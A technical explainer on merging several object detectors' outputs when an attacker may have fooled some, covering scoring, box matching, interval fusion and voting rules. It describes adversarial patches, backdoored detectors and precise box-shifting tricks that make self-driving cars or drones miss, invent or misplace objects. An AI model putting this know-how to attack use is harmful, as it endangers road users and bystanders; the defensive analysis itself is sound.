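# Combining the outputs of several object detectors when an attacker may have fooled some of them

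## What detectors report and what an attacker can change

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of the things it finds. Each entry, called a detection, consists of a box around something in the image, a class label such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, drones and surveillance systems base decisions on these lists. Some of these systems run several detectors on the same scene and merge the results. The set of detectors is called an ensemble, each detector is a member, and the procedure that merges the members' detections into one final list is a fusion rule.

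People usually run several detectors to improve accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, rather than to resist attacks. A detector works best on images like those it learned from and loses accuracy in new places or weather. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of emergency response after a disaster, where no representative images of the scene exist in advance. Detectors with different training miss different objects, so merging their lists can recover some of what each one missed. In the paper's tests on 15 sets of simulated aerial images with mixed weather, a simple vote among six detectors had an average F1 (an accuracy score explained below) of 0.64, against 0.55 for the best single detector.

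Combining detectors can also protect against attack. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), a review, lists ensembles among six families of defence. Chow, in *Robust Learning Frameworks and Algorithms for Scalable Data Systems*, found that a carefully chosen team of detectors reduced the effect of several known attacks and also raised accuracy when there was no attack. An attack tuned to one detector often fails on another, so the detectors that are still correct can outvote the one that is wrong. This works only while the fooled detectors, meaning those whose output on the scene is wrong because of the attacker, are too few, or their errors too inconsistent, to control the result.

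### From candidate boxes to a final list

A detector produces its short list in several steps, which *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes for YOLOv3, a fast and popular detector. The network first generates many candidate boxes all over the image. Each candidate has a position, a width and height, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object) and a probability for every class. The confidence score is the objectness score multiplied by the highest class probability. The detector discards candidates below a confidence threshold and then removes duplicates, because one car may produce many overlapping boxes.

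Clearing duplicates requires a measure of overlap. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. At an offset of 50 pixels, the IoU drops to 5,000 / 15,000, or 0.33.

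Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats the process on the remaining boxes. Most detectors built on convolutional networks still use NMS, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), but newer designs, including YOLO26 itself and the transformer-based DETR family, learn to output one box per object and skip this step. The difference matters for security because some attacks exploit NMS directly. Daedalus, for example, shrinks the candidate boxes until they barely overlap, so NMS deletes none of them and the output fills with false objects.

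### How evaluators score a detector

Evaluators compare a detector's list with boxes that people have marked as correct. A detection commonly counts as right if its label matches and its IoU with a marked box is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, for which *TargetFinder* (2026), a paper on finding buttons and other controls in screenshots, gives the usual formula:

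F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a scene contains 10 objects, and a detector outputs 8 detections, of which 6 are correct. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by marking everything in the scene or by marking only the object it detects with the highest confidence.

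F1 depends on where the operator sets the confidence threshold. A lower threshold finds more objects but usually lets in more mistakes. Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes performance across confidence thresholds. For each class, evaluators plot precision against recall as the threshold changes and take the area under the curve, then average these areas over all classes. mAP@0.5 counts a box as correct if its IoU is above 0.5. The stricter mAP@0.5:0.95 averages the results over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so detectors that place boxes more accurately score higher.

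Jocher and colleagues report mAP between 40.9 and 57.5 per cent for the five sizes of YOLO26 on COCO, a public benchmark of everyday photographs. These figures can be compared with others only if they use the same images and the same version of the score. Without an attack, one YOLOv3 design in the *TOG* experiments scored 83.43 per cent on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, and 54.89 per cent on COCO.

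### Four ways to make a detector wrong

An object detector reports which objects are present, where each one is and what class it belongs to, and an attacker can target any of these, whereas an image classifier gives only one answer per image to change. *TOG*, which first circulated in November 2019, was an early demonstration that one method could produce the attacker's choice of several distinct errors. A hiding attack removes real objects from the output. A fabrication attack adds objects that do not exist. A mislabelling attack leaves the box in place but changes the class, for example from stop sign to umbrella.

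The method runs training in reverse. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. Chow and colleagues held the weights fixed and adjusted the image:

new image = clip(old image − α × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image))

Here α is a small step size, and "clip" keeps every pixel within a set distance of its original value. For hiding, the desired output is an empty list. For mislabelling, it is the detector's correct list with the labels changed. For fabrication, the attacker flips the sign of the loss, which pushes the output away from the correct list. Ten steps were enough, and no pixel changed by more than about 3 per cent of its range, which people do not notice. The mAP of YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC fell from 83.43 per cent to 0.31 under hiding, 1.41 under fabrication,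 and 1.73 or 4.58 under mislabelling, depending on which wrong label the attacker chose.

The collapse in mAP looks much the same in all these cases, although the errors behind it differ. Returning to the scene with 10 objects makes the difference visible:

| Situation | Detections | Right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Hiding: 3 right detections vanish | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
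| Fabrication: 12 false objects appear | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mislabelling: 3 right labels change | 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Hiding objects mainly lowers recall and fabricating them lowers precision, but in this example both attacks result in an F1 of 0.40. F1 alone therefore can't show whether a car is about to fail to detect a pedestrian or brake for an object that isn't there. A mislabelled object counts as both a false report and a missed object.

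Researchers therefore also report an attack success rate, the share of attacked images or frames in which the attack achieves its aim, though the unit varies. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to *TOG*, counts objects for hiding and mislabelling but whole images for fabrication, where a single extra detection counts as success. A 90 per cent success rate is thus a weaker result for fabrication than for hiding.

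An attacker who hides a stop sign from a car's detector can cause the car to drive through a junction, and a fabricated stop sign can make it brake hard in moving traffic. If the detector reports a real stop sign in the right place but with the wrong label, the car has no reason to stop. A search drone flies past a person if an attack removes the person from its detections or changes the label to vegetation.

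These risks depend on how long the vehicle remembers a detection. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial cars commonly remember a detected sign until they pass it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must then fool the detector throughout the approach, whereas fabricating one takes only a single success. If each attack had an independent 90 per cent chance of working in each frame, then over ten frames hiding would succeed about 35 per cent of the time and fabrication almost always.

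Misplaced boxes are a fourth kind of error, which is easy to overlook because the object is still detected and correctly labelled. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a printed pattern for a vehicle's body. As another car drives past and its viewing angle changes, the pattern makes the detected three-dimensional box drift a little further in each frame. The passing car's software interprets the drift as the patterned vehicle cutting in, and brakes or gives up overtaking. In tests on recorded driving data from the nuScenes dataset, the attack caused hard braking in up to 87.5 per cent of cases. Ju and colleagues penalised changes to the box's confidence, size and heading when designing the pattern, so a fusion rule that compares only labels and scores would have little basis for detecting the attack.

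For drones, the size of the box can matter more than its position. A drone that follows a person commonly judges distance by the size of the person's box. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracking box shrink. The drone reacts as if the target were moving away and flies closer, until it crashes or someone can catch it in a net. When the attacker had full knowledge of the tracking model, the attack pulled in the researchers' own drone in every physical trial. It also worked on three commercial drone models from DJI and HoverAir. The attack targeted a tracker, which follows one chosen object from frame to frame, but a detector's box feeds into distance estimates in the same way.

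### How an attack reaches the ensemble

The changes in *TOG* were digital, so an attacker would have to alter the image file before the detector reads it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes how later research moved to patches, strong local patterns that an attacker can print and attach to an object. An attacker can use a patch without access to the victim's computer. Every camera pointed at the scene captures the patch, so it reaches all camera-based members of an ensemble at once.

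An attacker can still change the image digitally at several points between the lens and the detector. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, studied interference that corrupts the camera's image in the hardware, before any software processes it. Every detector that shares the camera receives the corrupted image, but a detector with its own camera may be unaffected.

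An attacker may also control a member outright. *ODPure* (2026) deals with backdoored detectors, which mislabel objects, miss them or report objects that aren't there when a hidden trigger appears in the scene. An operator could unknowingly install one by downloading a ready-made detector from an untrustworthy source. An intruder who can rewrite a member's output on its way to the fusion rule can cause the same errors without a trigger. Leiva and colleagues assume roughly this kind of attacker, who can change members' predictions but cannot retrain the members.

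A patch may fool only some of the members, even if all of them see it. The attacker usually optimises it against one network and one set of training images, and Bayer, Münch and Becker (2024) point out in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* that it may not work on other networks. The pattern exploits the particular features that one network has learned to respond to. Other detectors may also lack the component that an attack targets. For example, several early attacks disrupt the stage in which the Faster R-CNN detector proposes regions to examine, which single-stage detectors such as YOLO don't have.

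Image size and viewing angle also affect how well an attack works. Chow and colleagues altered images until a Faster R-CNN detector scored 2.64 per cent mAP at 600 by 600 pixels. When they shrank the same images to 300 by 300, the detector scored 50.15 per cent, because resizing had blurred the fine detail the attack relied on. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), patches made for YOLOv2 worked well on its successor, YOLOv3, from some directions around a car but poorly from its side.

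An attack transfers when it is made against one detector but also fools another. How well attacks transfer varies greatly between pairs of detectors, and results on commercial products are also uneven. Wang and colleagues tried published hiding attacks on four car models, in 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source model and car. Twenty-eight combinations had no effect, but certain functions of certain cars failed 100 per cent of the time.

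Transfer can also be partial. In tests by Chow and colleagues, an image that made one detector miss every object caused different mistakes in another. This is better for fusion than both detectors making the same mistake, because different mistakes do not reinforce each other.

### Describing the attacker

A claim that a fusion rule withstands attack means little unless we know how many detectors the attacker can fool, whether the attacker can make their errors agree, and how much the attacker knows. The number of detectors fooled depends largely on the method of attack. A backdoor in one downloaded model compromises that detector alone, while a patch that transfers well between detectors may fool all of them. If every detector is wrong about an object, a rule that only selects among their detections cannot recover the correct one.

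Fooled members differ from members that err by chance because an attacker can coordinate their errors. In an ensemble of six members choosing among four classes, each member might mislabel 10 per cent of objects, independently of the others and with no preference among the three wrong labels. At least three members would then agree on the same wrong label for only about one object in 500. An attacker who controls three members can produce that agreement on every object. Leiva and colleagues used this in their test attack, which forced three of six detectors to output the same wrong class. They note that voting rules rely on a hidden assumption that members err independently.

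In practice, chance errors are not fully independent either. Fog, darkness and small objects cause errors in many detectors at once, and members trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes. One in 500 is therefore optimistic, and agreement between members on a wrong label does not prove an attack.

The attacker's knowledge has two parts, and the first is what they know about the individual detectors. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms: a white-box attacker knows a detector's design and weights, a black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the results, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Black-box attackers often build the attack on one or more detectors they have and rely on it transferring to the target.

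The attacker may also know the fusion rule. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and this knowledge can make the attack much easier. If the system keeps every object that at least one detector reports, the attacker can insert a false obstacle by fooling a single detector, but hiding a real one requires fooling every detector that would have found it. If the system requires most detectors to report an object, inserting a false one is harder, but the attacker can hide a real one by fooling just enough detectors to bring the count below the required number.

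## Matching boxes that show the same object

Before detectors can vote on an object, the fusion step has to determine which of their boxes show it. Detectors return different numbers of boxes, and two detectors rarely draw exactly the same box around the same car.

Counting labels does not show whether detectors found the same object. Chow and Liu published an example with the code for FUSE, a 2021 fusion method that groups boxes by partitioning a graph. In the example, three detectors return seven boxes for one image: three labelled "train", two "person", one "car" and one "potted plant". Both "person" boxes come from the same detector, YOLOv3, and lie in different places. A count of labels would give "person" two votes, although only one detector reported any person and its two boxes do not show the same person.

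Leiva and colleagues assume that the boxes are already matched, with a single name for each object shared by all models, so any matching error carries into their fusion rule. *AdROD* (2026), a defence for self-driving cars, avoids matching finished boxes by measuring disagreement between detectors at aligned anchors, the fixed grid positions from which a detector predicts its boxes. This requires detectors whose grids line up, so an ensemble of different designs usually has to match finished boxes instead.

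### Greedy grouping

The common method resembles NMS, except that it collects overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes the basic loop for a single detector, and *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) adds a limit of one box per detector. Put together, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Pool the boxes of all members and sort them by confidence.
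2. Start a group with the most confident box left in the pool.
3. From each other member, add the box that overlaps most with the starting box, provided their IoU reaches a set threshold.
4. Take the group out of the pool and return to step 2 until no boxes remain.

With a threshold of 0.5, the seven boxes in the FUSE example form five groups. The three "train" boxes make one group, and each of the other four boxes is in a group by itself.

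The limit of one box per member stops a fooled detector from voting several times by drawing near-copies of one false object. Weighted Boxes Fusion, a widely used method from *Weighted boxes fusion* by Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva (2019), has no such limit. It lowers the confidence of a group that contains fewer boxes than the ensemble has members, but it counts boxes regardless of which member drew them. In an ensemble of three, one detector that outputs three near-identical boxes gets the same score as three detectors that agree. Running NMS on each member's list first removes ordinary duplicates, but an attacker who controls a member's output can add them back afterwards. *FORUM*, by Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), prevents repeated votes by counting the distinct models in a group.

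Limiting each group to one box per detector also helps in crowds. If one detector reports two people standing close together, their boxes may otherwise overlap enough to be put in the same group, which drops one person from the final list. With the limit, the second box stays in the pool and can start its own group.

Designers must also decide whether boxes need the same label to match. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) and *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) both group boxes by class and overlap. Grouping by overlap alone is more useful against mislabelling attacks. Suppose a fooled detector labels a stop sign as an umbrella. If boxes must also share a class, its box goes into a separate group, so the stop sign loses a vote and a false umbrella appears in the same spot. Grouping by overlap alone keeps the boxes together, so a vote can settle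 the conflict between their labels.

### How the threshold changes the groups

The "train" boxes show how much depends on the threshold. Their coordinates, in the order left, top, right and bottom edge, are:

- Faster R-CNN: (125, 179, 215, 313), confidence 1.00
- SSD512: (138, 197, 205, 300), confidence 1.00
- YOLOv3: (135, 193, 211, 299), confidence 0.98

SSD512's box has an area of 67 × 103 = 6,901 pixels and lies entirely inside Faster R-CNN's box, which has an area of 90 × 134 = 12,060 pixels. Their IoU is therefore 6,901 / 12,060, or 0.57. The IoU is 0.67 for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and 0.84 for SSD512 and YOLOv3. SSD512's and Faster R-CNN's boxes tie for the highest confidence, so either could start the group.

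| Threshold | Starting from Faster R-CNN | Starting from SSD512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All three together | All three together |
| 0.6 | Faster R-CNN with YOLOv3; SSD512 alone | SSD512 with YOLOv3; Faster R-CNN alone |
| 0.7 | SSD512 with YOLOv3; Faster R-CNN alone | SSD512 with YOLOv3; Faster R-CNN alone |
| 0.9 | Three separate boxes | Three separate boxes |

All three detectors found the train with near-certainty, but at a threshold of 0.6 their boxes no longer form one group, and the grouping depends on how the program breaks a tie. A rule that requires two votes still reports the train, one that requires all three misses it, and one that accepts any single report outputs two trains.

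Other grouping methods treat the middle case differently. Sato and colleagues link every pair of boxes whose overlap is above the threshold, then treat each connected set as a group. At 0.6, YOLOv3's box would connect the other two, putting all three in one group. *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (2023) looks for cliques, sets in which every box overlaps every other by more than the threshold, and the three boxes don't form one at 0.6. Grouping by connected sets tolerates loosely drawn boxes, but a chain of overlaps can also join neighbouring objects, and an attacker could add a box that completes the chain.

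No single threshold is best. *Tracking Feral Horses in Aerial Video Using Oriented Bounding Boxes* (2026) uses 0.3 to group detections of heads and tails. Solovyev and colleagues found that about 0.55 was close to optimal for one ensemble on Open Images, a large public collection of labelled photographs. For two detectors on COCO, they found that 0.59 gave the best mAP@0.5 and 0.75 gave the best mAP@0.5:0.95. They tuned these values for accuracy on ordinary images, with no attacker in mind.

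### Splitting a group by moving a box

An attacker can exploit the threshold without hiding anything or changing a label. If two detectors draw identical boxes of width w and the attacker shifts one sideways by d pixels, then

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a distance d, they stop matching once d exceeds w × (1 − t) / (1 + t), where w is their width and t is the threshold on their intersection over union. That limit is a third of the width at a threshold of 0.5, a quarter at 0.6 and a seventh at 0.75. For a distant pedestrian whose box is 20 pixels wide, a shift of 7 pixels is enough to prevent a match at a threshold of 0.5.

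Real boxes already disagree a little, so the attacker often needs a smaller change. In the train example with a threshold of 0.6, every matching pair includes YOLOv3's box. Suppose the attacker fools only YOLOv3 and moves its box 16 pixels to the right, about a fifth of its width. Its IoU falls to 0.51 with Faster R-CNN's box and 0.58 with SSD512's. Those two boxes have an IoU of only 0.57 with each other, so no boxes match and each forms its own group. A rule that requires two votes now reports no train, although two correct detectors each found it with a confidence of 1.00. At a threshold of 0.5, the same attack fails because the two correct boxes still match.

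A low threshold admits boxes that are further from the object, and these can pull the final box away from it.

### Choosing the final box

Once a group is complete, the fusion step has to produce one box from it. The simplest choice is to keep the most confident box, which is what NMS does when it runs on the pooled list. Weighted Boxes Fusion instead averages each coordinate, using the confidences as weights. For the left edges x₁, x₂, … of the boxes in a group, with confidences c₁, c₂, …, the result is

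x = (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …) / (c₁ + c₂ + …)

Weighted Boxes Fusion goes through the boxes in order of confidence, compares each with the current averages of the existing groups, and recalculates a group's average whenever a box joins. Averaging can give better results than any single detector when the detectors' errors point in different directions. Solovyev and colleagues combined four versions of the RetinaNet detector on Open Images. The best single version had a mean average precision (mAP) of 51.8 per cent. Combining all four with non-maximum suppression (NMS) gave 54.4 per cent, and Weighted Boxes Fusion gave 56.7. A related method, non-maximum weighted fusion, also takes into account how much each box overlaps with the most confident one. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues, 2026) compared several fusion methods on driving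 images, and non-maximum weighted fusion gave the best mAP.

Two other choices do less averaging but are more resistant to outliers. The median takes the middle value of each coordinate separately. The medoid, which Sato and colleagues use, is the box in the group that has the highest total IoU with the others.

To measure the difference, suppose the attacker fools Faster R-CNN and moves its box 18 pixels to the right without changing its confidence. Eighteen pixels is the largest whole-pixel shift at which both other boxes still match the moved box at a threshold of 0.5. The table also includes a shift of 300 pixels, to show what happens when no grouping step removes the stray box. Faster R-CNN is tied for the highest confidence, and the tie goes to it because it comes first in the published list.

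| Method | Final box before the attack | Largest movement of an edge, 18-pixel shift | Largest movement of an edge, 300-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident box | (125, 179, 215, 313) | 18 | 300 |
| Confidence-weighted average | (132.7, 189.6, 210.3, 304.0) | 6.0 | 100.7 |
| Median of each coordinate | (135, 193, 211, 300) | 3 | 3 |
| Medoid | (135, 193, 211, 299) | 0 | 6 |

Keeping the most confident box gives the attacker full control whenever the fooled detector has the highest confidence. The confidence-weighted average passes on about a third of the shift here, but only because all three confidences are nearly equal. If the two correct detectors each had a confidence of 0.5 and the fooled one had 1.0, the average would pass on half of the shift.

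If an attacker fools one of three members, the median of each edge always lies between the values from the two correct members. The medoid is similarly protected, because a false box can become the medoid of three only if it overlaps each correct box at least as much as the correct boxes overlap each other. In this example, that means an IoU of at least 0.84 with both. Neither method helps if the attacker fools two of the three in the same way. A printed pattern that makes boxes drift, like the one by Ju and colleagues, would defeat the median if it transferred to most members.

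Sato and colleagues found that averaging boxes can be inaccurate even without an attack. They asked three large multimodal models, which accept both images and text, to draw a box around a described object, and one of the three drew very loose boxes. When a box needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct, averaging got 70.2 per cent correct and the medoid 69.8 per cent. At an IoU of 0.9, averaging fell to 16.7 per cent and the medoid to 37.2 per cent.

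In ordinary conditions, the median box is about as accurate as the average box, according to Wei, Ball and Anderson (2018) in *Fusion of an Ensemble of Augmented Image Detectors for Robust Object Detection*. They ran one YOLO detector on several altered copies of each image, for example brighter or blurred ones, and fused three boxes per object. The mean IoU with the correct box was 0.672 for the median and 0.668 for the average on traffic cones, 0.687 and 0.693 on cardboard-style box objects, and 0.797 and 0.800 on pedestrians. The fused boxes all came from the same detector, so the comparison may not carry over exactly to detectors of different designs.

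### Interval rules that tolerate faulty sensors

A similar problem arises when combining readings from thermometers and other sensors. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) has each sensor report a range that contains the true value unless the sensor is faulty. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, at least n − f ranges contain the true value. The fused range therefore runs from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least n − f ranges. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) uses a computer proof system to check that this range always contains the true value.

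The guarantee is only useful if the fused range stays narrow. Marzullo proved that if fewer than half of the sensors are faulty, the fused range is no wider than at least one of the reported ranges. If half or more are faulty, they can stretch it without limit. Fewer than a third must be faulty, rather than fewer than half, if a faulty sensor can report an excessively wide range without being recognised as faulty.

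The rule needs a range, but most detectors give each edge as a single number. Suppose the operator allows every detector an error of 10 pixels either way. The ranges for the train's left edge are then 115–135 for Faster R-CNN, 128–148 for SSD512 and 125–145 for YOLOv3. If one detector may be faulty, a value must lie in at least two of these ranges, so the fused range is 125–145. If the attacker moves Faster R-CNN's box 18 pixels to the right, the fused range becomes 128–148.

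The fused range from Marzullo's rule can jump when a reading changes only slightly. If the attacker moves Faster R-CNN's left edge to 158, its range just touches SSD512's at 148, and the fused range is 128–148. If the edge moves one more pixel, the two ranges no longer touch, and the upper end of the fused range drops to 145. A later rule by Schmid and Schossmaier avoids such jumps, and Rushby generally prefers it for that reason. *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) defines this rule's fused range as running from the (f + 1)th largest lower end to the (f + 1)th smallest upper end. For three members with one faulty, these are the medians of the lower and upper ends. In the example, the rule gives 128–148 whether the edge is at 158 or 159.

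The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, from 1996, adds a single best estimate. It splits the line wherever the number of overlapping ranges changes and discards the pieces covered by fewer than n − f of them. It then averages the midpoints of the remaining pieces, weighting each by its number of overlapping ranges. *Quantum-Enhanced Distributed Sensor Fusion* (2026) gives its limit as fewer than a third of the sensors, so one faulty sensor requires at least four in total. Three members are too few for the guarantee, but they show how the calculation behaves:

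- Before the attack, the pieces are 125–128, 128–135 and 135–145, with two, three and two overlapping ranges. The estimate is (2 × 126.5 + 3 × 131.5 + 2 × 140) / 7 = 132.5.
- After the 18-pixel shift, the estimate is 138.7, a movement of 6.2 pixels.
- After the 300-pixel shift, only the overlap between the two correct members remains, and the estimate is 136.5, a movement of 4 pixels.

The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm discards the wild value but counts the plausible one, so it does no better than the weighted average against the small shift. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar, 2022) describes networks in which many computers each fuse the readings and a faulty sensor may send them different values. In these networks, Brooks–Iyengar improves on Marzullo's rule by making the computers' results agree more closely in the worst case. An ensemble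 with one fusion step has only one result, so it gains little from this.

### When four coordinates must agree

No published work appears to have applied Marzullo's rule or Brooks–Iyengar to the boxes of an ensemble of detectors. Wei and colleagues come closest, splitting each box into a horizontal and a vertical interval and weighting the inputs by how much these intervals overlap, which keeps a distant outlier from shifting the result. Their method offers no bound on the number of faulty inputs.

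Applying the interval rules to boxes would mean fusing four numbers, and *Masking Failures of Multidimensional Sensors* (Chew and Marzullo, 1991) shows how many more reports the extra dimensions require. A report on one number is a range with two ends. At most f reports can fail to reach any given end of the fused range, so with more than 2f reports, at least one covers it completely. A report on four numbers is a four-dimensional box with eight faces, so by the same reasoning, it takes more than 8f reports to guarantee that one covers the fused box completely.

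| Fooled members | One coordinate | Four coordinates, error ranges of different widths | Four coordinates, equal error ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 17 | 5 |

These numbers of members are needed to keep the fused region no larger than a region that one member reported. With fewer members, but still more than 2f, the fused region contains the truth and has a limited size, but it may be larger than any single report. If faulty members can report excessively wide ranges undetected, tolerating one fooled member requires ten members instead of nine.

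An operator can bring the requirement back to three by giving every detector the same allowance for each edge, which makes their error ranges equal. The allowance must be large enough for the least precise correct detector, because a smaller one could make a correct detector look faulty. In the train example, the top edges lie between 179 and 197, so all three ranges overlap only if the allowance is at least 9 pixels.

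Some methods estimate the ranges from data. Yang and colleagues obtain several sets of detections from one DETR-type detector and use their spread to draw a 95 per cent confidence interval around each edge. If those intervals were accurate and errors in the four edges were independent, about 19 per cent of boxes would have at least one true edge outside its interval. Under Marzullo's guarantee, each of those boxes would count as faulty, even without an attack.

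The usual shortcut is to fuse each coordinate separately, as the multidimensional version of Brooks–Iyengar does. Chew and Marzullo proved that this meets the same bounds on size, but it discards information. Separate fusion still counts a detector's left edge when its right edge is impossible, even though the left edge is then suspect too. The final box can also combine edges from different detectors, as it did when the median took three edges from YOLOv3 and the bottom edge from SSD512.

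Missing boxes reduce the protection further. Marzullo allows the operator to remove a sensor that has visibly failed, provided that n and f both drop by one. In an ensemble of five that allows for two faulty members (n = 5, f = 2), a correct detector that misses a small object counts as one of the two faults, so the guarantee covers only one fooled member among the remaining four.

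## Voting rules and how many fooled detectors they survive

Matching groups the boxes that appear to show the same object. The fusion step must then decide whether each object is real and what label to give it. Most ensembles do this by voting, and the voting rule determines how many detectors an attacker has to fool.

### Rules that count reports

Three common rules come from Casado-García and Heras, in *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*, published in 2020. Their program pools the members' boxes, groups those that share a class and have an IoU above 0.5, and keeps or drops each group according to its size:

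- The affirmative rule keeps every group, so one report is enough.
- The consensus rule keeps a group if its boxes number more than half the members.
- The unanimous rule keeps a group only if it has as many boxes as there are members.

The program discards the record of which member drew each box, so the operator has to add the limit of one box per member.

With that limit, all three are versions of a quorum vote, which keeps an object if at least q of the n members report it. The affirmative rule sets q to 1 and the unanimous rule sets it to n. Some commercial tools let the operator choose q. For example, Roboflow's *Detections Consensus*, a ready-made fusion step, has a setting called "required_votes".

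Papers define consensus slightly differently, and the difference matters when an ensemble has an even number of members. Casado-García and Heras require more than half the members to agree, which means four of six. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* accepts half, which means three of six. Suppose the program groups boxes by class, and an attacker makes three of six members label a stop sign as an umbrella while the other three label it correctly. If the program requires four votes, neither label qualifies and the sign is missing from the final list. If it requires three, both qualify, and the list has a stop sign and an umbrella in the same place.

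On ordinary images, the best rule depends on the kind of mistake the detectors tend to make. Casado-García and Heras combined five detectors on PASCAL VOC. The affirmative rule, which accepts every report, had an mAP of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for consensus, 0.51 for the unanimous rule and just under 0.70 for the best single detector. The affirmative rule helped because these detectors made few false reports but missed different objects.

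The order changed in a test that ran one YOLO detector on several altered copies of microscope images to find stomata, the pores on plant leaves. The detector made more false detections than misses.

| Rule | False reports | Missed stomata | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector, no voting | 2,341 | 1,239 | 0.90 |
| Affirmative | 3,600 | 836 | 0.88 |
| Consensus | 1,551 | 1,330 | 0.92 |
| Unanimous | 589 | 5,567 | 0.80 |

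Casado-García and Heras left defence against attacks to future work. Under attack, an operator can't choose a voting rule from the detectors' usual mistakes, because the attacker decides whether the fooled detectors report objects that aren't there or miss real ones.

### What a silent member counts for

A detector may report nothing because no object is present, it missed the object, it crashed, or an attacker hid the object from it. The affirmative rule ignores detectors that report nothing, while a quorum vote in effect counts them as votes that no object is present.

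Leiva and colleagues tested several ways of voting on an object's label, which differ mainly in how they treat detectors that don't report the object. A plurality vote ignores those detectors and picks the most common label among the rest. Their quorum version also requires more than half of all detectors to report the object, under any label. Their strict version counts "no detection" as one more label, so it drops the object if that label gets the most votes.

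Other rules combine confidence scores instead of counting reports. Weighted Boxes Fusion, by Solovyev and colleagues, averages the confidences in a group and multiplies the result by the share of detectors that contributed a box, so each detector that reports no box lowers the score. *Confidence-Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (Jadhav, Karekar and colleagues, 2025) obtained its best accuracy with "max" scoring, which uses the highest confidence in the group regardless of how many detectors contributed a box.

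In one of their images, three of four detectors found a weapon, with confidences of 0.81, 0.42 and 0.30, and the fourth found nothing. Max scoring gives 0.81. With equal weights, Weighted Boxes Fusion would give (0.81 + 0.42 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.38. If an attacker hid the weapon from the most confident detector, the max score would drop to 0.42 and the Weighted Boxes Fusion score to 0.18. If the attacker instead made one detector invent a weapon with a confidence of 1.0, max scoring would give the false weapon 1.0 and Weighted Boxes Fusion would give it 0.25.

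The rules can disagree completely about the same object. Suppose six members process an image of a stop sign partly covered by a branch. Two fooled members report an umbrella with a confidence of 0.95. Of the four honest (not fooled) members, one reports a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 and three report nothing. In the table, plurality and its variants group boxes by overlap alone, and the other rules group them by both overlap and class.

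| Rule | Effect of a silent member | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | None | Stop sign and umbrella |
| Consensus | Counts against the object | Nothing |
| Unanimous | Removes the object | Nothing |
| Plurality | None | Umbrella |
| Plurality with a quorum of four | Counts against the object | Nothing |
| Strict plurality | One vote for "nothing" | Nothing |
| Weighted Boxes Fusion | Lowers the score | Umbrella 0.32, stop sign 0.13 |
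| Max scoring | None | Umbrella 0.95, stop sign 0.80 |

None of the voting rules outputs only the stop sign. Three misses by detectors that had not been fooled were enough to let two fooled detectors determine the output or to remove the stop sign from it.

A crashed detector needs separate treatment, because its empty list looks the same as an empty list from a working detector that found no objects. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, describe a similar problem in a system that combines whole-image classifiers to estimate whether a picture is AI-generated. Their software at first recorded a failed classifier as a score of 0.0, which meant "certainly real". They then marked failed scores as missing and left a trained fusion model to handle them. For a single-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing and the fifth was 0.019, which strongly indicated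 "real". The fusion model still put the probability that the image was AI-generated at 0.9985, because its training had not included missing scores.

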